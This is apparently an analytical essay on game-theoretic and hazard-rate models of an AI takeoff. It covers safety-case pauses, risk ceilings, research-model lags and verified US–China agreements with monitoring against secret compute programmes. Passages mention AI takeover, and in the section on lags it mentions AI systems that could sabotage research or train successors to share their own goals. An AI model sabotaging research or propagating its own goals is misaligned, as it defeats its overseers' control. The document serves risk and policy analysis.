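Gan's capability index, F, runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. He assumes that, at full speed, the hazard per unit of capability is proportional to 9^F, so the second half of the index contributes three times as much hazard as the first. He sets the scale so that the cumulative hazard over the whole takeoff is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

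The monthly hazard rises much faster than the hazard per unit of capability because development speeds up. By the end, better models make research ten times as fast for the same computing power, and growth in computing power makes it another 2.8 times as fast. Development is therefore 28 times as fast as at the start, while the hazard per unit of capability is nine times as high. Multiplying the two gives the roughly 250-fold rise in the monthly hazard.

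Next, Gan needs to know how much protection safety research provides. He represents the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. During the pause, the lab continues its usual safety research and its computing power does not grow. Afterwards it follows the full-speed path, a year late. If safety knowledge grows by σ a month, the regime's 40 percent requires

0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

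The first term is the risk during the pause. It starts at 0.00235 a month, the state hazard of the first model, because Gan assumes half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard. The second term is the original cumulative hazard, reduced by a year of extra knowledge. The right-hand side is −ln(1 − 0.40).

The solution is σ = 0.0861, so a month of safety research removes 1 − e^(−0.0861), or 8.3 percent, of all later hazard. A year removes 64 percent, which lowers the hazard after the pause from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

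The 8.3 percent comes from the difference between the 75 and 40 percent in the example, spread over a delay that Gan chose. The calculation uses no results from safety research. The next table repeats it with other choices.

| Length of the pause | Chance of catastrophe with the pause | Later hazard removed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40% | 15.6% |
| 12 months | 40% | 8.3% |
| 24 months | 40% | 4.4% |
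| 12 months | 50% | 5.8% |
| 12 months | 60% | 3.6% |

The bottom two rows matter because Lifland and colleagues expected the regime to push companies towards safer designs, better monitoring and withdrawing models that misbehave, as well as provide extra time. If those measures account for part of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, a month of research reduces risk by less than Gan infers. They also wanted most of the extra time late in the takeoff, when smarter AI systems could help with safety, whereas Gan puts all of it at the beginning. His race model cannot be fitted if the risk after the pause is above about 49 percent, because no prize would then produce the assumed research share.

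Writers at the AI Futures Project have since become more doubtful about the regime. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argued that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expected safety cases to give companies a stamp of approval while they carried on. Larsen and Dean estimated that their own plan would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid progress they expect once AI does AI research) by a year. They called this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". If that means the risk with the delay is above 50 percent, and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, a month of research removes less than 5.8 percent of later hazard. The comparison is loose because their delay would come from a different policy.

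Gan's figure does fit another of the group's judgments, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At 8.3 percent a month, lowering the risk from 75 to 5 percent would take an initial pause of almost four years. No pause of this kind could bring the risk below 2.7 percent, because the first model creates that much risk during the pause.

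### One total, many curves

A forecast for the whole takeoff doesn't determine when the danger comes. All four hazard curves in the next table reach 75 percent after 18 months.

| Hazard during the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe by month 6 | By month 12 | By month 15.1 | By month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily to zero | 54% | 71% | 74% | 75% |
| Constant | 37% | 60% | 69% | 75% |
| Rises steadily from zero | 14% | 46% | 62% | 75% |
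| Gan's curve | 4% | 15% | 29% | 75% |

Capability reaches the middle of Gan's index at month 15.1. By then, a constant hazard would have accounted for most of the 75 percent, while under Gan's curve three quarters of the cumulative hazard is still to come. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the available facts fit several versions of the model with different implications.

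The shape of the hazard also affects the estimate of how much safety research helps, even when the three judgments from the worked example stay the same. If the full-speed hazard were constant and half of it were state hazard, the first model would already have a state hazard of 0.039 a month, about 16 times Gan's figure. A 12-month pause would then be much more dangerous in itself. Each month of research would have to remove 12.5 percent of later hazard, instead of 8.3 percent, to still reach 40 percent.

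Gan's steep curve is the more plausible of the two, since the systems at the end of the takeoff are far more capable than those at the start. Lifland and colleagues also thought that the early stages might carry less risk. But lower early risk is also consistent with the steady rise in the third row, and a regulator would need to act much earlier if the risk rose steadily than if it followed Gan's curve.

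The split between state and step hazard is even harder to determine. Companies that always develop at full speed pass each capability level at only one speed, so even a perfect record of the monthly hazard would show only the sum of the two. Separating them would require comparing companies with the same safety knowledge that passed the same level at different speeds. Gan's equal split is an assumption, and it matters because a pause stops only the step hazard.

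### What survival proves

AI has not caused a catastrophe so far, which is some evidence that the hazard has been low. If the monthly hazard λ had been constant for 36 months, the chance of surviving them would be e^(−36λ), which falls to 5 percent when λ is 0.083. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a constant hazard above about 8 percent a month. A hazard at that limit would mean a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a year.

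It would take 25 years of survival to show in the same way that the hazard is below 1 percent a month. Aviation safety standards are much stricter, even though the field has far more experience to draw on. Lifland and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A hazard of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate per hour. They conclude that AI risk assessment has to be forward-looking, because learning from failures doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible.

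The calculation also assumes a constant hazard, but the models in this field assume that it rises with capability. Three years without a catastrophe while the safety gap was small therefore provide almost no evidence about the hazard when the gap is large.

On Gan's curve, evidence of the danger could arrive late. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the takeoff follows this curve and that it carries no danger at all. After 12 safe months, they should still give the dangerous case a probability of 46 percent, because the chance of surviving that long was 85 percent even if the danger was real. If the dangerous case had a constant hazard instead, the same safe year would lower its probability to 28 percent. A steep hazard therefore adds to the danger by making the early months look reassuring.

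Near misses could provide more evidence than survival alone because they happen more often than catastrophes. But estimating the hazard from them requires knowing what fraction of such incidents would become catastrophes, and no catastrophe has happened from which to calculate that fraction.

### If the total is lower

Many forecasters would put the total well below 75 percent. Gan cites the surveys of AI researchers, with medians of 5 to 10 percent, and the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. At the other end, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months.

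Samotsvety's forecast, like the surveys, includes futures in which companies slow down or the takeoff never happens. Someone who gave a full-speed takeoff a one-in-three chance, and saw no risk otherwise, could accept the 75 percent figure for that case and still report 25 percent overall. Christiano's range gives dates without a probability, so it can't be converted into a hazard.

If the totals did describe the same 18 months, they would have very different implications for the race. The next table treats each total as a constant hazard and converts it to a rate per three years, the time unit in the running example of Fudenberg and Koh's game. In that example, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.5, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 1.0.

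| Chance of catastrophe over 18 months | Cumulative hazard | Average monthly hazard | Hazard per three-year unit | What two firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 7.7% | 2.77 | Pace |
| 25% | 0.29 | 1.6% | 0.58 | Race or pace |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.59% | 0.21 | Race |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.28% | 0.10 | Race |

The range of expert opinion thus covers every outcome of the game. This translation is rough because it assumes that the hazard of a short takeoff continues indefinitely. It also depends heavily on the profit terms. If the time unit were 30 years, profits would respond much more slowly to capability, all four hazards would be above 1.0, and the firms would pace in every row. Even with better forecasts of catastrophe, predicting a race would require some measure of how quickly capability turns into profit.

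The total risk matters less for comparing safety policies. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the full-speed risk is set lower. The cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases, but the absolute benefit is 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. A lower total therefore weakens the case for an expensive policy without changing which policy reduces risk most.

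Part of this stability comes from how Gan adjusts the calibration. When he lowers the full-speed risk in his race model to 25 percent, he also lowers the risk under the safety-case regime from 40 to 10 percent, so that the regime cuts the cumulative hazard by the same proportion as before. A month of safety research therefore still removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. If he had instead kept the ratio between the two probabilities, the regime's risk would be 13.3 percent, and a month of research would remove only 5.9 percent of later hazard.

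### Keeping the hazard or keeping the total

Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so Gan also varies its productivity. He then has to decide what to hold constant, because the 75 percent already includes the protection that safety research provides during the takeoff.

One option is to keep the hazard of an unprotected model fixed. If research is less productive, the lab has less protection at each level of capability, so the full-speed risk rises. The other option is to rescale the hazard so that the full-speed risk is always 75 percent. If research is less productive, the models must then be less dangerous than Gan first assumed, because otherwise the full-speed risk would exceed 75 percent.

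| Productivity of safety research | Full-speed risk, hazard fixed | Full-speed risk, hazard rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99% | 75% |
| Half the fitted value | 94% | 75% |
| Fitted value | 75% | 75% |
| Twice the fitted value | 32% | 75% |

Whether the hazard is fixed or rescaled can change how useful a policy looks. At half the fitted productivity, the 12-month pause from the calibration lowers the risk by 13 percentage points (from 94 to 81 percent) if the hazard is fixed and by 18 points (from 75 to 57 percent) if it is rescaled. The pause reduces later hazard by the same proportion in both cases, but a given proportional cut lowers the risk by fewer percentage points when catastrophe is almost certain.

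Gan uses the fixed hazard for his theorems on what a regulator can guarantee, and the rescaled one to compare policies. A regulator who wants a guarantee has to consider that safety research may be worse than expected while the models are just as dangerous. Someone who trusts the 75 percent forecast and doubts only the explanation for it should rescale. But results based on different hazards shouldn't be compared with each other. For example, Gan's finding that a slowdown adds 5.4 points of risk when safety research achieves nothing uses the rescaled hazard. With the fixed one, the risk at full speed would already exceed 99 percent, so it couldn't rise by that much.

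### For and against a made-up calibration

Gan describes his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. A scenario is worth publishing because people who argue about pacing already have beliefs about how long the takeoff will last, how dangerous it will be and how much a delay would help, and a calibration shows what else they would have to believe. Anyone who accepts all three of the example's judgments, and thinks the regime works only by providing an extra year at the start, must also accept a high value for safety research. If 8.3 percent a month seems too optimistic, they should reconsider one of the judgments.

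In a calibration, doubling the assumed length of the pause roughly halves the estimated productivity of research, but cutting the full-speed risk from 75 to 25 percent leaves that estimate unchanged if the regime's proportional effect stays the same. Researchers who want to improve the model would therefore learn more from testing how much a safety method reduces dangerous behaviour than from another survey about the probability of catastrophe.

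The main argument against putting numbers on the hazard is that they look more certain than they are. Gan reports the monthly growth of safety knowledge as 0.086116, but this figure comes from round numbers that Lifland and colleagues made up for an example. Later calculations build on it. The estimate of how strongly the prize drives the race depends on the productivity of safety research, which depends on the assumed pause, which depends on the example. Gan tests alternatives, but changing one input at a time can understate the uncertainty when several may be wrong together.

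Citing Gan's results could also be circular. If the AI Futures Project, or a government, used them to support a safety-case regime, it would be citing its own assumption that such a regime reduces the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The calibration takes that assumption as an input, so it can't test it.

Putting numbers on the hazard is worthwhile on balance, but some of the results are more trustworthy than others. The finding that early pauses have little downside depends on the hazard starting low, which is plausible but unmeasured. The exact risk left after any policy depends on nearly every assumption, so a difference of a few percentage points is no reason to prefer one policy over another.

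## Risk ceilings, pauses and verified agreements

A regulator who slows AI development usually wants to promise that the danger will stay below some limit and that the delay will be short enough to keep ahead of a rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can promise both before anyone knows how productive safety research is. His *risk ceiling* caps the monthly hazard rate, and his *development deadline* caps how much later each level of capability may arrive than it would at full speed.

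In his scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. This is close to the 1 percent that Lifland and colleagues used as an example. The deadline is 12 months, because they estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The deadline applies at every level of capability, so a company may not fall 18 months behind and make up the time later, because a rival could overtake it in between.

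### How much safety knowledge a ceiling requires

The hardest model to keep under the ceiling is the last one. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge S multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so the ceiling requires

2.82 × e^(−S) ≤ 0.0492, which means S ≥ ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05.

This is enough knowledge to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.

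At the fitted productivity, a lab that uses the usual 5 percent of its computing power for safety adds 0.0861 to S each month. If it used all of its computing power for safety, the share would be 20 times as large, but S would grow only 2.74 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5√20), because only half of the usual growth depends on the share, and that half rises with the share's square root. S can therefore grow by at most 0.236 a month, so it takes at least 17.2 months to reach 4.05.

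The full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so the lab has 30 months. If safety research is only a fraction a as productive as the fitted value, the minimum time is 17.2/a months, which exceeds 30 when a is below 0.57. A regulator that cannot rule out such low productivity cannot promise both the ceiling and the deadline, whatever rule it writes. Reordering the work doesn't help, because the calculation already gives safety research all the computing power for the whole period.

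The logarithm makes strict ceilings less demanding than they look. With a ceiling of exactly 1 percent per company, the minimum time rises to 19.3 months and the minimum productivity to 0.64. A ceiling one tenth as high as Gan's would add just under 10 months to the minimum time.

### Learning first, then developing

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but not sufficient, because the lab must also develop its models. Gan finds a policy that keeps both promises, which he calls *learn-then-replay*. The lab does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the full-speed path a year late.

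Growing computing power lets a lab that starts a year late develop at full speed and still spend most of its computing power on safety. Without the delay, a lab at full speed uses half of its computing power for capability research. Computing power quadruples in a year, so the late lab needs only one eighth of its computing power for the same research and can spend the other seven eighths on safety.

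Development brings back step hazard, which equals state hazard in this scenario, so the last model's hazard must be halved once more. This raises the required S to 4.74. At a productivity of 0.69, the year of learning adds 1.96 to S and the 18 months of development add 2.78, for a total of exactly 4.74. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor shown that none exists.

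At the fitted productivity of safety research, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At a lower productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance. Gan compares this 8 percent with the 75 percent, but full speed would carry a risk of about 88 percent if safety research were that much weaker and the models just as dangerous.

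Customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates that they lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, because computing power and model quality grow so fast that most of the value comes near the end. Over two years, they lose all of the value. The five-year figure is a poor guide to whether companies could accept the policy, since few could go two and a half years without revenue.

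Customers lose less under the policy when the regulator has better evidence. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the lab can learn for 7.5 months and then divide its computing power between capability research (21 percent), safety (40 percent) and customers (39 percent). Customers then lose 4.1 percent of five-year value and 52 percent of two-year value, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

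All of this assumes that lessons from early models still protect later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end of the takeoff, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, more than the fitted value. This assumption is the policy's weakest point, because the policy does all of its initial learning on the least capable model.

### Early pauses and late ones

An early pause protects more of the development that follows, but safety research can use better models if the pause comes later. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its computing power from capability work to safety. After the pause, the lab follows the full-speed path and devotes its usual share of computing power to safety.

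| Productivity of safety research at the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that still protects the last model | Best month to start | Catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Catastrophe with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

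Even in the last row, waiting lowers the risk by just 3 percentage points. If the regulator delays the pause until month 9.2 and the first row turns out to be true, the chance of catastrophe rises by 9 points, from 15 percent to 24. Someone choosing between those two dates should therefore wait only if they think the last row is nearly three times as likely as the first. This could change if safety research improves much more steeply, but nobody has measured how steep the improvement will be.

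A ceiling also limits when a pause can start. For the technology in the last row and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard low enough. If the pause starts earlier, too little knowledge survives to protect the last models, and if it starts later, the lab has already exceeded the ceiling. The best permitted start is month 13.5, which leaves a 32 percent chance of catastrophe. A pause at month 9.2 would leave a 27 percent chance, but the ceiling rules it out. No 12-month pause of this kind keeps the hazard below Gan's own ceiling of 0.0492.

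### Comparing the rules

Lifland and colleagues proposed three alternatives to a ceiling: minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, a temporary pause during which all computing power serves customers, and a lag on the models that companies use for AI research. Gan added a pause that funds safety research and a minimum safety share taken entirely from customers.

The next table gives the chance of catastrophe under each rule. Gan adjusts every rule except the last so that its longest delay is 12 months, and he rescales the hazard so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk.

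| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of the fitted productivity | Productivity triples during the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% | 12% |
| Pause, research computing power to safety | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| Pause, everything to customers | 63% | 69% | 62% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | Over 99% | 10% |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 87% | 56% |
| 25 percent for safety, taken from customers | 46% | 68% | 39% |

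The ceiling does surprisingly badly in the first column because the lab slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, in month 13.1. For the rest of the 30 months, it slowly advances models that are already highly capable, at a hazard of almost 5 percent a month. A lab that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe without ever breaking the rule.

Learn-then-replay satisfies the same ceiling with a risk of 2 percent, so the risk depends heavily on how a company complies. A cap on cumulative hazard would avoid this problem because, as Gan notes, it would bound the probability of catastrophe directly. A cap of 0.51, for instance, would limit that probability to 40 percent however long development took. Gan adds that such a cap would face the same conflict with the deadline.

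The rules also have different effects if safety research is less productive than expected. Minimum shares and pauses keep the dates fixed, so the risk rises, whereas a ceiling keeps the hazard fixed and lengthens the delay. Gan's ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. He compares this to the choice between pollution taxes and pollution limits, analysed by the economist Martin Weitzman in 1974, where each policy fixes one outcome and leaves the other uncertain.

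Lags do poorly for a similar reason to ceilings. To use up the 12 months, Gan has to set a lag of 21 months, so that researchers work with models that old. The lag slows development most when capability has recently risen fastest, so the extra months come late, when the lab has dangerous systems. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag adds 16.8 percentage points of risk.

But Gan's model leaves out the main arguments for lags. Lifland and colleagues expect a lag to postpone the point at which AI systems can sabotage research or train their successors to share their own goals. A lag would probably also mean that the public gets new models before companies use them for research, which would give society more time to respond. If sabotage by research models is the most likely route to catastrophe, lags are better than they look in the table.

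The last row shows how much a safety requirement can do without any slowdown. In his paper on computing power, Gan asks whether the extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research delays the end of the takeoff, when the lab can turn that computing power over to customers. The larger the share customers would get then, the more they lose from a delay. Above a certain share, taking the computing power from customers now causes a smaller loss.

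### Who would measure the hazard?

To enforce minimum shares, auditors have to check what companies do with their computing power, and safety research is hard to tell from capability research. Lifland and colleagues would avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the share for capability research would then fund the work alone, while its competitors could also use the results. A pause in which all computing power serves customers is simpler to enforce, since auditors need only confirm that nobody is training or improving models. To enforce a lag, they must identify which models are doing AI research.

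A risk ceiling requires someone to estimate the hazard itself. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government average the forecasts of several outside assessors with employee-level access, using the same weights for each company.

They acknowledge that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could hide favouritism behind a judgment that nobody can prove wrong. They also note that assessors who concentrate on near-term risk might give companies little reason to do long-term safety research.

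If the assessors reported only half of the true hazard, a company could comply for 30 months with up to a 95 percent chance of catastrophe. The assessors would also have to judge models that don't exist yet, because learn-then-replay has to begin in month 0, more than a year before the full-speed hazard reaches the ceiling. A regulator who looked only at current danger would see no reason to start then.

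### Compliance and assumed productivity

Companies may not obey a rule, but Gan says he is asking what it could achieve if they did. He points to research suggesting that regulators can detect large amounts of computing power and distinguish training from serving customers, but concedes that safety research is harder to identify. He also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate under every rule, but a company limited to a small research share could buy more chips to regain its speed.

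Gan's answer to the objection about productivity is stronger. The regulator only has to rule out values below some minimum, not know the exact value, and he shows how the promises weaken as that minimum falls. But the minimum is still a fraction of a number fitted to an invented example. In absolute terms, the regulator would need evidence that a month of ordinary safety research removes at least 4.8 percent of all later hazard for both promises to be possible, and at least 5.8 percent for learn-then-replay to work. No such evidence exists, and Gan concludes that measuring this effect would make a joint promise practical.

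He also reports that the required productivity stays at 0.57 when the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent. It stays the same because he lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the ceiling is 0.0102 a month. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the minimum learning time would fall to about 10.5 months and the required productivity to 0.35. People who expect less danger would therefore find the original ceiling much easier to meet.

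### A rival outside the rule

The 12-month deadline is only a stand-in for a rival. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models one explicitly: a follower country six months behind the leader, whose safety research is half as productive. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the gap in capability between them, G, shrinks at the rate

a + δG,

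where a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. The follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a at the moment the leader stops.

Copying slows as the gap closes, because less remains to copy. A follower six months behind can therefore take 12 months to catch up. To match those two figures, Gan sets δ to 10.6 percent, which implies that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. That share fits Lifland and colleagues' argument that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use American algorithms. But Gan derives the share from an assumed lag and catch-up time, so it isn't independent evidence for their argument.

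The next table shows the combined risk from both countries when the leader restrains itself and the follower races.

| Leader's policy | Catastrophe, if the danger ends when one country finishes | Catastrophe, if both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5 percent for capability, 25 percent for safety | 41% | 86% |
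| 12-month pause, everything to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 97% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

In the middle column, the ceiling and the lag make the world less safe, although both reduce the risk from the leader's own systems. They hold the leader back when its capability is already high, which gives the follower, who knows less about safety, time to build equally dangerous systems.

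The middle column assumes that the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the leader's restraint achieves little under any of these policies. Better protection against theft and copying would help in the first case. Halving δ lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, and if the leader uses the extra time to pause, the risk falls from 29 to 18 percent.

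### Why verified restraint runs out of time

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other. In Gan's scenario, a joint 36-month pause lowers the risk to 2.3 percent, again assuming that the danger ends when one country finishes. But each country has to trust that it would discover cheating in time to respond.

The time a follower would need to catch the leader by cheating shrinks as the pause goes on, even if nobody cheats and the visible gap in capability stays the same. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more of it. The follower would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months after two.

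Gan uses a simple game to work out when cheating becomes too tempting. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other races. Inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of m per month. If they do so within the response window w, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff. Cheating succeeds with probability e^(−mw), so pausing is at least as good when

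e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which means mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so m can be at most 0.0556. The response window must then be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from cooperation.

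| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

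In the second row, the limit is the point at which the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. The follower in the last row is still six months behind but no longer relies on copying. It would catch up in 4.4 months, so near-equals need much cheaper monitoring before they can begin a pause.

The minimum level of monitoring would make cheating unprofitable on average, even though inspectors would catch a cheat in time in only 32 percent of cases. A government worried about its security would probably insist on much better odds, which would shorten the agreement.

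### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost himself, and says no evidence guides the values that governments place on survival and control. The dates are sensitive to these choices. The example assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe when both countries pause and 40 percent when both race. With the figures from his own scenario, 2.3 percent and 80 percent, racing is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart when the other country cheats. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. If the risk when both race is 25 percent, cooperation ends at month 0.1.

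The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the scenario itself, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first after restarting on schedule. Being overtaken during the pause therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for military purposes. Gan acknowledges this, and also that the game omits false alarms and repeated negotiations. He expects repeated negotiations to make cooperation easier and false alarms to make it harder. Even when cooperation is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

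He tests the assumption that only the follower's window shrinks. If the leader could also cheat, and a year's worth of full-speed progress gave it a decisive advantage, cooperation would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The game also omits the risk that a country opening its data centres to inspectors may reveal things that weaken its security.

Even with these changes, the response window shrinks while computing power grows. This is a serious problem for *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, which includes a five-year pause from 2035. Under that plan, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited clusters. Lifland and colleagues worry about this growth for another reason. If an agreement collapsed, the unused computing power could produce a very fast takeoff. *Plan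 A* would therefore give each side the ability to destroy the other's computing power. A verified limit on new chips would address the shrinking window more directly, because in Gan's model the window shrinks only as fast as the follower's computing power grows.
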